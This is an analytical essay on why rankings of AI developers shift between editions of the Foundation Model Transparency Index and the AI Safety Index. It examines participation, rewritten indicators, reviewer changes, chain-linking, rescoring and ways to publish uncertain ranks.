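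The old rule is still no better, because it leaves out companies that refuse to cooperate, which are probably the less open ones. The share of companies willing to report fell from 74% to 30%, a sign of declining openness that the old rule would have hidden. The 2024 average was also too high to represent the industry. If the five companies that didn't report that year had averaged 25, as the six without their own reports did in 2025, the 2024 average would have been about 49.

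Writing its own report can raise a company's score because the report can include information the company had never published. In 2025, this mattered most for the "upstream" indicators, which cover training data, computing power and other resources used to build a model. For 59% of those indicators, only companies that wrote their own reports earned a point. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its upstream score fell from 15 points to zero. Anthropic also stopped writing its own report, but it commented extensively on the researchers' version, and its total score fell by only five points.

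Some of the gap between companies that wrote their own reports and those that didn't is probably real. Wan and colleagues compared the two groups on six indicators that researchers can check from public sources, such as whether a company has released its model's weights or published a change log. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points out of six, and the others averaged 3.5.

The previous edition shows the same effect in the other direction. In 2024, Bommasani and colleagues kept the 100 indicators from 2023 but asked companies for reports for the first time. The average score rose by 21 points, and by 19 among the eight developers in both editions. AI21 Labs gained 50 points for the same model. New information that companies released during the process added 14.2 points to the 2024 average, which would otherwise have been about 44. This counts as real change on a disclosure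 scorecard, but companies released the information because the researchers asked, so a drop in participation could easily undo the gain.

### A rewritten checklist

Of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition, nine are unchanged, 36 are adapted from earlier ones and 55 are new. Wan and colleagues made some of the adapted indicators stricter. In 2024, for example, a developer earned a point for any clear description of several things its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically optimised for in the later stages of training.

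Other requirements became easier. A developer now has to name only its five largest data sources of each kind. If a supplier holds a figure that the developer lacks, such as the energy use of a rented data centre, the developer can earn the point by saying so and naming the supplier. It isn't obvious whether the new list is harder overall. The paper's main text reports no attempt to score the 2024 disclosures against the 2025 indicators, so the matched fall of 6.1 points still reflects both the change in the test and changes in what companies disclosed.

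The best evidence of real regression comes from comparing the disclosures themselves. In 2024, AI21 Labs published the amount of computation used to train its flagship model (6 × 10²³ operations), the energy it used, its carbon emissions and the size of its training data. In 2025, it published none of these figures for its new flagship. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but didn't name a provider in 2025. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4.

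Wan and colleagues chose these cases as examples of regression, so the cases don't show how common regression was. Both also involve new models. AI21 Labs disclosed less about its new model than it had about the old one, but didn't withdraw any earlier figures. Mistral's score also depended on which model was treated as its flagship. The company lost the point for open weights because the researchers scored Mistral 7B, an open model, in 2024 and Mistral Medium 3, a closed one, in 2025.

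Part of IBM's 31-point rise may come from clearer instructions. For the first time, the researchers gave companies an example of a satisfactory answer for each indicator, and nearly all of IBM's answers follow the format of those examples. But the examples couldn't supply the information itself, and IBM disclosed information on six indicators that no other company satisfied.

Small changes in a company's score between editions may be noise from marking. Two researchers marked every item independently, disagreed on 206 of 1,400 marks in 2024 and 138 of 1,300 in 2025, and settled their disagreements by discussion. If they had tossed a coin for each disputed mark instead, the change in a company's score would have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. Noise of that size could easily explain Amazon's two-point fall, but not Meta's 29-point fall.

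The 2025 paper may contain two versions of its data. Meta has 31 points in most passages but 28 in one, and Anthropic has 46 and 43. Only the higher figures reproduce the published average of 40.69. The lower ones could be left over from an earlier round of scoring. Companies could respond to their draft scores, and this stage raised scores by an average of 9.71 points, which is more than the matched fall between the two editions.

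### The AI Safety Index from winter to summer

In its July 2026 summary, the Future of Life Institute announced that "Meta improves and xAI deteriorates". These are the scores in that edition beside those that the Future of Life Institute had published in December:

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 | Both times |
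| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 | Both times |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 | Both times |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | Winter only |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 | Both times |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | Summer only |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 | Neither time |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 | Neither time |
| Mistral | Not included | 0.33 | | Not in summer |

Mistral's arrival is the easiest change to account for. It lowers the summer average from 1.39 to 1.27, but it doesn't affect any other company's rank because Mistral came last. With absolute grading, adding a company shouldn't affect the other companies' scores either.

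The two new indicators, on major safety incidents and military use, belong to the Current Harms domain. If they had caused the general decline, grades should have fallen most there. Converting the published letters to grade points gives a rough comparison for the eight returning companies:

| Domain | Indicators | Companies up | Companies down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | 1 | 6 | −0.6 |
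| Current Harms | 7, then 9 | 4 | 2 | +0.1 |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | 3 | 2 | +0.1 |
| Existential Safety | 4 | 2 | 0 | +0.1 |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | 2 | 5 | −0.4 |
| Information Sharing | 10 | 2 | 6 | −0.3 |

Grades fell mainly in three domains whose lists of indicators stayed the same. One possible cause is a change in the evidence. The summer survey asked companies more detailed questions about their financial and commercial ties to outside testers, so that reviewers could judge the testers' independence. This may have lowered some grades for Risk Assessment.

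Another possible cause is the panel. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman left it and Robert Trager joined, which reduced the panel from eight reviewers to seven, six of whom had served before. When one of n reviewers in a domain leaves, the domain score changes by

(average of all n grades − grade of the reviewer who left) / (n − 1)

If five reviewers give a company an average of 1.5 and the reviewer who gave it 2.5 then leaves the panel, the score falls by 0.25. If that reviewer had been equally generous to every company, all the scores would fall by the same amount. Outsiders can't check whether this explains a drop in scores without the individual grades.

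The grades can also fail to reflect changes that the reviewers describe in words. According to the summer summary, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development on their own if risks became too high. One reviewer said this undermined safety frameworks "across the board". Yet Anthropic's and Meta's grades for Safety Frameworks rose, OpenAI's stayed the same and only Google DeepMind's fell. More detailed frameworks may have outweighed the weaker pledges.

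### Meta, xAI and OpenAI

Meta's rise from sixth to fourth place doesn't by itself show whether Meta improved. It would have come fourth even if its score had stayed at 1.10, because both xAI and Z.ai fell below that. It would also have come fourth if its score had risen to 1.32 and the other companies' scores had stayed the same.

Meta's grade in Current Harms fell from a D+ to a D-, so the new indicators are unlikely to explain the rise in its overall score. Its grade in Information Sharing rose from a D- to a D+. Answering the survey counts as an indicator in that domain, and Meta answered the summer survey but not the winter one. If the institute rounds domain scores down to a letter, this domain accounts for between 0.05 and 0.17 of the 0.22 rise in Meta's overall score. Answering the survey may also have helped Meta in other domains. Nearly half of the questions are about whistleblowing,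 which belongs to Governance and Accountability, and Meta's grade there rose from a D to a D+.

Meta's best evidence of real improvement is in Safety Frameworks, where its grade rose from a D+ to a C-. Reviewers judge that domain by published documents, and the institute credits Meta with a more detailed account of how it identifies risks and models threats. Meta's bug bounty also covers catastrophic risks. But the institute notes that Meta was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which weakens the case for real improvement in governance.

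For xAI, the survey may have had the opposite effect. Its grade fell from a C to a D in Information Sharing and from a D to an F in Governance and Accountability. Together, these drops account for between 0.17 and 0.43 of its 0.52-point fall. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, but it might also find none if a company had such a team and stopped answering questions. Other parts of the fall, such as the drop from a D+ to a D for its published safety framework, are harder to attribute to unanswered questions.

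DeepSeek didn't answer either survey, and its score still fell by 0.55, slightly more than xAI's. A fall of that size can therefore happen without any change in survey participation. Only one company started answering and only one stopped, which is too few to reliably estimate the survey's effect from these scores.

Part of xAI's fall in rank may come from the new indicators. Its Current Harms grade was an F in both editions, while Z.ai's rose from a D to a C- and Alibaba's from a D+ to a C-. Averaging the letter values for the other five domains puts xAI fourth among the eight companies in winter and fifth in summer, instead of seventh. However, the letters are coarse, and xAI leads Alibaba by only 0.06 in that summer average. The C- grades may also reflect the two companies' benchmark results rather than the new indicators, and the published letters don't show which.

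OpenAI's overall score fell by only 0.03 points, from a C+ to a C, but it moved more within individual domains, with grades falling in three of the six and rising in two. Its Risk Assessment grade fell from a B to a C+, which suggests that its risk assessment got worse, yet a reader could infer an improvement from the summer summary's statement that OpenAI "now leads in Risk Assessment". The lead means only that the reviewers now placed OpenAI ahead of Anthropic, whose grade had also fallen from a B to a C+.

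### Matching companies, indicators and reviewers

The simplest remedy is to compare only what appears in both editions. If M is the set of companies in both and K the set of unchanged indicators, the matched change is

(1/|M|) Σ_(i in M) (1/|K|) Σ_(j in K) (z_ij2 − z_ij1)

where |M| and |K| are the numbers of companies and indicators, and z_ij1 and z_ij2 are company i's results on indicator j in the earlier and later editions. This removes the effect of entrants, leavers and new indicators. It doesn't remove the effect of better searching or stricter marking, so it is still an upper limit on what the makers can attribute to behaviour without further checks.

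Comparing only the companies and indicators that appear in both editions can leave very little data. The 2024 and 2025 editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index share nine companies and nine indicators, which gives 81 pairs of marks. On a scale of 0 to 100, one changed mark would move a company's matched score by about 11 points. Wan and colleagues used this matched set to study how the wording of disclosures had changed.

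Matching can also hide the problem that led the makers to change the scorecard. If companies move into military work and the makers add an indicator for it, a comparison that leaves out the new indicator won't show the resulting decline. A matched sample also leaves out companies that refuse to take part, and their refusal may be the most important change of the year.

When a scorecard uses expert grades, its makers can also compare grades from the same reviewers. The Future of Life Institute could publish a second set of changes based only on the six people who graded both editions, counting each person's grades only in the domains they graded both times. Those averages would show whether the change of panel affected the results. They would reveal an individual grade only in domains with a single returning reviewer, which the institute could leave out.

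### Rescoring old evidence

Matching can't show how much harder a new checklist is. To find out, the makers can apply the new rules to the old evidence.

Suppose that a company scored 60 in the old edition and 45 in the new one. The makers take its old report, mark it against the new indicators and get 48. The new rules then account for 12 points of the fall, and the company's disclosures for the other three:

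method change = 48 − 60 = −12

change in disclosures = 45 − 48 = −3

The old report covers only the old questions. The company may already have had public information on a new topic that year, but nobody had asked about it. If that information would have earned another four points, the correct rescored figure is 52, and the company's disclosures really fell by seven points. Treating missing answers as failures therefore exaggerates the effect of the new rules and hides real decline.

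For the 2025 transparency index, researchers could limit this problem by rescoring only the 45 indicators that are unchanged or adapted from earlier ones. They could also score the 2025 reports against the 2024 indicators. If the two calculations show similar changes in disclosure, the choice of indicators matters little. If they disagree, the index's makers should publish both results, because whether disclosure rose or fell then depends on which kind of disclosure the reader cares about.

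Searching for old answers creates another bias. Wan and colleagues used an AI agent alongside human researchers for the six companies that didn't write reports. The agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed for an average of 13 indicators per company. A team that rescored 2023 with such an agent might find disclosures that the original team overlooked. Correcting those scores would be a data revision, which the makers should record separately from the effect of the new indicators.

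### An edition graded both ways

Scorecard makers can avoid rescoring incomplete evidence by planning one overlap edition. In that edition, they collect evidence for the old and new indicators at the same time and publish two scores for every company, one under each set of rules. Because the companies, date and researchers are the same for both scores, the difference between a company's two scores is the effect of the new rules.

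For the transparency index, scoring every company on both the old and new lists would have taken much more work. The lists share nine indicators, so the researchers would have needed marks on another 91 for each of the 13 companies, or 1,183 in addition to the usual 1,300. The 2025 edition already took a year. Scoring only a few companies from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking on both lists would take less work, but it couldn't correct every company's score.

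The AI Safety Index would have needed much less work. Only the Current Harms domain gained indicators, so each of its reviewers could have graded the nine companies twice, first on the evidence for the seven old indicators and then again after reading the files on incidents and military use. The order matters because a reviewer who has just read about a deadly military strike can't ignore it when grading a company's watermarks.

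### Chain-linking

An overlap also lets makers join two scales into one series. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 61 in version 4.1.1 of Artificial Analysis's index of model capability and 53 in version 4.3. The eight-point drop comes from the change of scale and doesn't show that the model became less capable.

Now suppose that a new model scores 57 on version 4.3. A reader who remembers Astra's 61 might think that the new model is weaker, although it is four points ahead on the current scale. Multiplying by the ratio of Astra's two scores puts the new model on the old scale:

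57 × 61 / 53 = 65.6

Adding the eight-point difference instead gives 65. The two methods agree well here because 57 is close to Astra's own score, but for a model with 20 points, the ratio gives 23 and the difference gives 28. One model isn't enough to show which method is right, so the scorecard's makers need several models across the range with scores in both versions. They also need to check that the models keep the same order. If the order changes, no conversion of the total scores can reproduce the old ranking.

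Chain-linking extends this to many editions. At each step, the makers measure the change since the previous edition with a single method, then add it to the linked series L:

L_t = L_(t−1) + S(t, m_t) − S(t−1, m_t)

Here S(t, m_t) is the score in edition t under that edition's method, and S(t−1, m_t) is the previous edition's score under the same method. Each step is a fair comparison, but small differences between the methods can add up over several steps, which statisticians call drift.

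An invented developer shows how drift arises. Its scorecard has two indicators, refusals of harmful requests and policy items. The makers weight them 60% and 40% when they compare the first two editions, then switch the weights to 40% and 60%:

| Edition | Refusals | Policy items | Score with old weights | Score with new weights | Linked score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 | | 60 |
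| 2 | 80 | 40 | 64 | 56 | 64 |
| 3 | 60 | 60 | | 60 | 68 |

Between the first two editions, the developer gains 20 points on refusals and loses 20 on policy, which raises its score by 4 under the old weights. It then reverses both changes, which raises its score by another 4 under the new weights. The developer is back exactly where it started, but its linked score has risen from 60 to 68. For a return trip like this one, the drift is

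Σ_j (w_j,old − w_j,new) × Δz_j

where Δz_j is the change in indicator j on the way out. In the example, this is 0.2 × 20 + (−0.2) × (−20) = 8. There is no drift if the weights stay the same. A direct comparison of the first and third editions under either set of weights would also reveal the error, so makers should run one every few years.

Dropping indicators can cause a similar problem. Suppose nearly every company publishes a whistleblowing policy, and the scorecard's makers replace that item with a harder one. The linked series keeps the points that companies gained for publishing their policies. If companies later withdraw the policies, the series doesn't fall, because the makers no longer score that item.

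In the transparency index, the measured change also depends on which companies are compared. The published average has risen by four points since the first edition in 2023, from 37 to 41. The average for the six companies in all three editions rose by seven, from 36 to 43. Linking each edition to the next through all the companies they share gives a rise of 19 points and then a fall of 6, for a net rise of 13. Most of the difference between 7 and 13 comes from IBM and Writer, which joined in 2024 and improved in 2025. None of these figures adjusts for the rewritten checklist, because a proper link would need 2024 scores under the 2025 indicators, and there are none.

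### Recalculating the whole series

A scorecard's makers can recalculate every past edition with the current method instead of joining the old scales together. This produces a back series, like the one the UNDP published for the Human Development Index. To do this, they keep the evidence from each edition, correct known errors, apply the current indicators and weights to all of it, and publish the results beside the original scores. Bommasani and colleagues cite the Human Development Index as evidence that an index can remain popular and trusted despite changes that complicate comparisons over time.

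A back series applies one method to all the years, so it has no drift. Its weakness is that more evidence is missing for earlier years. A current indicator on AI agents, for instance, may have had little meaning for the models of 2023. The makers can mark that indicator as not applicable and average the others, but then the earlier scores rest on fewer indicators. They can also start the series later, or publish separate series for topics with a longer history, such as training data.

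The transparency index is well suited to a partial back series. Its makers have published a report for each company in the 2024 and 2025 editions, and the adapted indicators can be traced to their predecessors. Marking 45 indicators for nine companies could produce comparable 2024 scores. That would take 405 marks, about a third of the marking in a normal edition.

For the AI Safety Index, the equivalent would be to give reviewers the winter evidence again along with the summer evidence, in random order. If they gave the winter files lower grades than in December, that would suggest standards had become stricter. The institute couldn't make the test fully blind, since reviewers would recognise the companies and many of the events. It could limit the work to the few cases that matter most, such as xAI's and DeepSeek's governance files, where a D became an F although the indicators had not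 changed.

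## What an unstable ranking can and cannot tell a reader

Someone who has seen how corrected benchmarks, late incident reports and new reviewers can move a ranking might decide to ignore safety rankings altogether. The argument would go like this:

1. A rank is informative only if it survives corrections that have nothing to do with performance.
2. Such corrections are common, and large compared with the gaps between developers.
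3. The ranks are therefore uninformative.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the first premise is too strict, and the second is true of only some comparisons.

### Rankings that are partly right

Take developers E, F and G from the simulation example, whose scores of 80, 76 and 72 each had an independent error of 3 points in either direction. For a reader with no earlier opinion, these are the chances of each true rank:

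| Developer | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| F | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| G | 0% | 25% | 75% |

The published order is informative even though it has a 50% chance of being wrong somewhere, which under the first premise would be a reason to discard it. Before seeing the scores, the reader could only have given each of the three developers a one-in-three chance of being first. With the scores, E's chance of being first is 75% and G's is zero. F could still have any of the three ranks, but it is twice as likely to be second as first.

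A better, weaker premise is that a comparison between two developers is informative to the extent that it changes a reader's estimate of which one is ahead. A reader can then judge each pair separately, and may find both solid and worthless comparisons in the same ranking.

Seth, Foster and McGillivray (2021), in *Weighting and comparison robustness with composite indicators*, give a strict test for a single pair. Country y is robustly ahead of country x if

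Σ_d w_d y_d ≥ Σ_d w_d x_d for every set of weights w in Δ

where y_d and x_d are the two countries' values on dimension d, and Δ contains all the weights that reasonable people might choose. Nobody has to try them all, because it is enough to check the corners of Δ. If each of three weights must be between 1/6 and 1/2, there are six corners, which are the six ways of assigning 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 to the dimensions. To test for data revisions, a scorecard maker would replace the set of weights with a set of plausible datasets.

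The share of pairs that pass depends heavily on what the tester varies. Seth and colleagues cite one study of the Human Development Index in which 70% of country pairs were fully robust to the choice of weights. In another study, which also varied the normalisation and aggregation, 75% of pairs were not robust. Among the top ten countries in 2014, only seven of 45 pairs passed.

They also tested changes over time for 123 countries and six periods between 1980 and 2013. Of 678 rises in the index, 581 held under every set of weights they allowed, but only seven of 60 declines did. Health, education and income were mostly improving, so a decline probably meant that one had fallen while another had risen, and the direction of the total depended on the weights. A news story about a company's fall is worth checking in the same way if the company got worse on some indicators and better on others.

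### How many pairs survive

Nobody has published a record of corrections to the AI Safety Index's evidence, so the second premise needs an assumption about their size. Suppose again that each company's score in each domain has an error with a standard deviation of 0.3. The nine companies form 36 pairs, and eight of those pairs are neighbours in the ranking.

If errors are independent across a company's domains, 30 of the 36 pairs have less than a 5% chance of being in the wrong order, including three of the eight neighbouring pairs. If each company has the same error in all six domains, 19 pairs still meet that standard, but none of them are neighbours. In that case, a reader could be confident that OpenAI belongs above Meta, but not that any company belongs above the one ranked directly below it.

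Large corrections can also leave the ranking mostly unchanged, as FrontierMath's did. The second premise should therefore compare the gaps between developers' scores with how much a correction differs from one developer to another.

Rankings differ in which positions are most secure. Adeleke and colleagues found that their country ranking was most secure at the top and bottom, which they describe as common for composite indices. South Sudan's rank interval contains only last place, while India, ranked 46th, has an interval from 37th to 55th. But Oh (2026), in *Position*, found that on the exam benchmark HELM MMLU, leads were least secure among the ten best language models. Frontier developers use similar methods and aim at similar benchmarks, so their models probably get similar scores. The top places in AI rankings, which readers care about most, may be the least certain.

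### Stability without meaning

A ranking can be stable because it measures very little. Suppose a scorecard gives a weight of 0.6 to whether a company has published a safety framework, scored 0 or 1, and divides the other 0.4 among indicators scored from 0 to 1. A company with a framework scores at least 0.6 and a company without one scores at most 0.4, so no correction to the other indicators can put the second company ahead. The same is true whenever the framework item's weight is above 1/2.

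A scorecard item that records whether a company has published a framework will rarely need correcting, because anyone can check whether the document exists. The division between companies with and without a framework would therefore change little when the data are revised. But readers would learn only which companies had published a document, which is weak evidence of safety.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) built an even more extreme case. They gave 100 imaginary models random scores on one task, then copied the task 100 times. The resulting benchmark was the most stable of all those they studied, although its scores contained no information about the models.

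Conversely, some indicators need frequent correction because they measure something important that is hard to observe. Incident counts rise as late reports arrive, but a safety scorecard without incidents would leave out direct evidence of harm. The expected squared error of a score is

bias² + variance

If leaving out incidents would misstate a company's safety by 8 points, and including them would add random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points, including them is better because the expected squared error is 25 instead of 64. Scorecard makers who dropped every indicator with a history of corrections would make their scores more robust to revisions, but could make them a less valid measure of safety.

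### The trade-off between diversity and stability

Zhang and Hardt wanted to know how much stability benchmark makers give up when they combine tasks that rank models differently. They measured this disagreement, which they call diversity, as

W = 1 − 12Σ / (n²(m³ − m))

where n is the number of tasks and m the number of models. To get Σ, they add up each model's ranks over all tasks, subtract the average total, square the differences and add them. W is 0 if every task ranks the models in the same order and close to 1 if the tasks' rankings have nothing in common.

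Sensitivity is the largest share of model pairs whose order an irrelevant change can reverse. For benchmarks that average scores, the irrelevant change is to replace some of a task's correct answers with random ones. If a share a_j of task j's answers stays intact, model i's score on the task changes from s_ij to

a_j × s_ij + (1 − a_j) × p_j

where p_j is the score expected against random answers. The second term is the same for every model, so random answers simply reduce the weight of task j. A partly wrong answer key has much the same effect. A computer then searches for the shares a_j that disturb the ranking most, and may replace 99% of a task's answers or more.

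These are three of the seven benchmarks of this kind:

| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs reversed | Largest move by one model, as a share of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

One of the 100 models on OpenLLM moved about 85 places in the ranking. Across the benchmarks, diversity and the share of reversed pairs correlated at 0.96.

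Zhang and Hardt also studied eleven benchmarks that use win rates. For these, the irrelevant change was adding weaker models to the top fifth of the ranking. The correlation was lower, at 0.61, perhaps partly because they had to estimate missing results to calculate diversity.

Part of this trade-off follows from the definitions. If one model beats another on every task, no change of weights can reverse their order, and benchmarks whose tasks rank models similarly have many such pairs. The sensitivity figures are worst cases, so they don't show what an ordinary correction would do. When the search had to leave at least half of each task's answers intact, the share of reversed pairs on OpenLLM fell from 54% to 13%, although one model could still move 45 places.

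In a later reply, Gordienko and colleagues object to Zhang and Hardt's use of Arrow's theorem for rankings by win rate. The theorem assumes that any combination of rankings can occur, but real metrics often follow a pattern. For instance, it may be possible to line up the models so that each metric's scores peak at one model and fall with distance from it. Safety testers might line up models from permissive to cautious. Scores on a test of helpfulness could then peak at the permissive end, scores on a test of refusals at the cautious end, and scores on a test of needless refusals somewhere in between.

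When the metrics follow this pattern, comparing models pair by pair gives a consistent ranking that doesn't depend on which other models are present. In HELM MMLU, Gordienko and colleagues found the pattern in all 57 exam subjects for 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and metrics (41%). However, errors in the results of the two models being compared can still change the ranking.

*Metritocracy* (2025) looks for a small set of metrics that can represent a large collection. If a sizeable group of metrics all place the same model near the top, the smaller set should include some of them. Fewer metrics would take less work to check, but each error would matter more. Scorecard makers can measure diversity and sensitivity in their own data with *BenchBench* (2024), a free software package from Social Foundations of Computation.

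### Whether more indicators would help

A common reply to all this is that makers should add indicators until the errors average out. Suppose that k equally weighted indicators have errors with a standard deviation of s and a correlation of ρ with one another. The error in the score then has a standard deviation of

s × √((1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k)

Using 100 indicators reduces the error to a tenth of s if there is no correlation, but only to about half of s if the correlation is 0.25, and adding more indicators cannot bring it below half.

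Oh argues that benchmark tasks are correlated because they share data sources and design choices. Oh compared pairs of leading models on ten public leaderboards and called a lead fragile if it failed at least one of three tests. To pass, the lead had to exceed 0.2 standard deviations of the differences between tasks, the leader had to win more than 60% of tasks, and removing 20% or fewer of the tasks could not reverse the order. Between 39% and 75% of leads were fragile, depending on the leaderboard. On MMLU, the rate hardly changed as Oh varied the number of subjects from seven to all 57.

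That experiment is inconclusive because the rate might have stayed the same even with independent tasks. A model that wins an average of 55% of subjects when there are seven will also win about 55% when there are 57. Adding tasks does reduce the uncertainty in the average, so a lead of 0.2 standard deviations equals 0.5 standard errors with seven independent tasks and 1.5 with 57. More tasks can therefore show more reliably which model has the higher average, but they can't make a narrow or uneven lead broad.

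The case against adding similar tasks is stronger in Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*. They studied AI agents, which consist of a model and a scaffold, the software that lets the model use tools and act. A scaffold can suit one model better than another, so testers who use few scaffolds may mistake a good match for a good model. Reliability here is the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between models. With unlimited tasks, it can reach at most

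σ_M² / (σ_M² + σ_MA² / n_a)

where σ_M² is the variance between models, σ_MA² is the variance from the match between model and scaffold, and n_a is the number of scaffolds. If the two variances are equal, the limit is 0.67 with two scaffolds and 0.8 with four.

Hardy and colleagues estimated how reliably nine agent benchmarks rank models, and found reliabilities from 0.15 to 0.84. Adding unlimited tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.10. But spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. Even after pooling, the order of many neighbouring models was close to chance.

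This is compatible with Zhang and Hardt's finding that diversity makes rankings less stable, because the two papers measure different things. Zhang and Hardt measure how far someone could move a ranking by reducing the weight of the tasks already in it, while Hardy and colleagues measure how well a ranking would predict results on new tasks and benchmarks. A ranking based on a diverse set can change more if one benchmark turns out to be broken, but it can still be the better guide to general performance.

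In a safety scorecard, the AI judge may have the same effect as the scaffold. Adding more harmful requests to the test won't correct a judge that is too lenient with one model's style of answer, but adding a second judge might reveal the problem. A scorecard maker with a limited budget should find out whether the requests, the judges or the benchmarks cause most of the uncertainty before paying for more of any of them.

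### Whether to combine the indicators at all

The economist Martin Ravallion calls composite indices "mashups". According to Seth and colleagues, he argues that producers are free to set many parts of such an index and that users need clearer warnings. He also asked why the weights of the Human Development Index had not changed in the twenty years since 1990. One way to address his objection is to publish the indicators separately, as Gray Swan does.

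When a scorecard reports results separately, a correction affects only the result it applies to. But anyone who has to choose one model must still decide how much each result matters, and may do so without noticing, whereas readers can criticize the published weights of a composite score. Separate results can also be noisier than their average, as the components of the Human Development Index were.

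Auditors usually keep the composite and publish its uncertainty. The Joint Research Centre built its COIN tool for such audits, and Adeleke and colleagues used an adapted version in theirs. They say their index's sensitivity shows where the data need work and is not a weakness, since better evidence on civil society would let them raise that pillar's weight above 0.1. They also defend averages that let good results offset zeros, because many countries have only begun to govern AI.

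Their defence is reasonable for the makers of an index, who can use the audit to decide what to improve. It is less useful to a reader who wants to know whether Pakistan (ranked 51st, with an interval from 50th to 71st) is really ahead of Ghana (ranked 56th, with an interval from 54th to 62nd).

Some publishers also want to change behaviour. Adeleke and colleagues aim partly to encourage accountability. Public scoring can have that effect, as it did in 2024, when the Foundation Model Transparency Index prompted disclosures.

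Instability weakens this incentive. Suppose two companies in the AI Safety Index are equally safe, and one then improves by 0.1 points. Without errors, the improved company would certainly rank higher. With the domain errors assumed earlier, the probability falls to 72% if the errors are independent across domains and 59% if they are identical. A company that expects its rank to depend on luck has less reason to pay for the improvement. Publishers can preserve more of the incentive by naming the indicators a company failed, because its staff can act on a missing whistleblowing policy more easily than on a fifth-place ranking.

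### Ways to publish uncertain ranks

Tiers are the easiest format to read. Splitting the AI Safety Index at its two widest gaps would put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in one tier, Meta in a second and the other five companies in a third. But these tiers would hide Anthropic's 0.65 lead over Google DeepMind, which is almost as large as Google DeepMind's lead over Meta. A new company with a score of 1.1 would also fill the gap that separates Meta from the third tier. Fixed boundaries avoid this problem, but a small correction can still move a company across one.

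Rank intervals show more, but readers can misinterpret them. If A is ahead of B in every simulation, while C is sometimes first and sometimes last, A's rank runs from first to second and B's from second to third. The intervals overlap even though the order of A and B never changes.

*Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues, 2024) proposes publishing each country's probability of holding each rank, as in the table for E, F and G. The paper randomly varies the weights in the Global AI Index, which ranks 62 countries on their AI capacity. Simulated data revisions would produce the same kind of table, but it would need 81 cells for nine companies and 3,844 for 62 countries, and few readers would study that many. The paper itself converts the probabilities back into a single ranking.

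A partial order lists only the secure comparisons and leaves the other pairs unranked. This is the most accurate summary of what a reader can conclude, but it doesn't divide companies into separate groups. With independent domain errors, for example, Z.ai is securely ahead of DeepSeek, but xAI, which is between them, can't be separated from either. Journalists would probably sort the companies by score anyway. The partial order also depends on how finely the scorecard's makers measure. One built from the domain letter grades would put Alibaba Cloud ahead of Z.ai, contrary to the overall scores.

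Makers can also let readers check the revisions. Adeleke and colleagues publish their survey data, scores and scoring script, so an outsider could correct a value and recalculate the index. If makers also archived every vintage and logged each correction with its date, reason, and old and new values, outsiders could measure typical revisions and see who had asked for them. Storage is cheap, but survey answers and individual grades may be confidential, and keeping the log takes staff time. The log would also contain only the errors that somebody had found, so careful makers could look worse than careless ones because they would have more corrections to report.

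A last option is to raise a company's grade only when its score reaches c + m and lower it only when the score falls below c − m, where c is the boundary between two grades and m is a margin. With a margin of 0.05 and the likely boundaries of the AI Safety Index, OpenAI would have kept its C+ in summer 2026 after slipping from 2.31 to 2.28. But Meta would have stayed at a D after rising from 1.10 to 1.32, just past the boundary at 1.3, even though its score changed about seven times as much as OpenAI's.

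It can also give the better grade to the lower score. A company that rose from 2.1 to 2.32 would still have a C, while OpenAI, at 2.28, would have a C+.

A margin of 0.05 would also be too small to prevent most accidental changes. With independent domain errors of 0.3, the overall score has a standard deviation of about 0.12, so a company whose true score is exactly on a boundary would have a 34% chance of scoring more than 0.05 above it. Cutting that chance to 5% would require a margin of 0.2, but most of the boundaries are only 0.3 apart, so the margins around neighbouring boundaries would overlap. With errors of that size, the Future of Life Institute would do better to drop the pluses and minuses, although Google DeepMind, at 2.01, would still be on the edge of a C.
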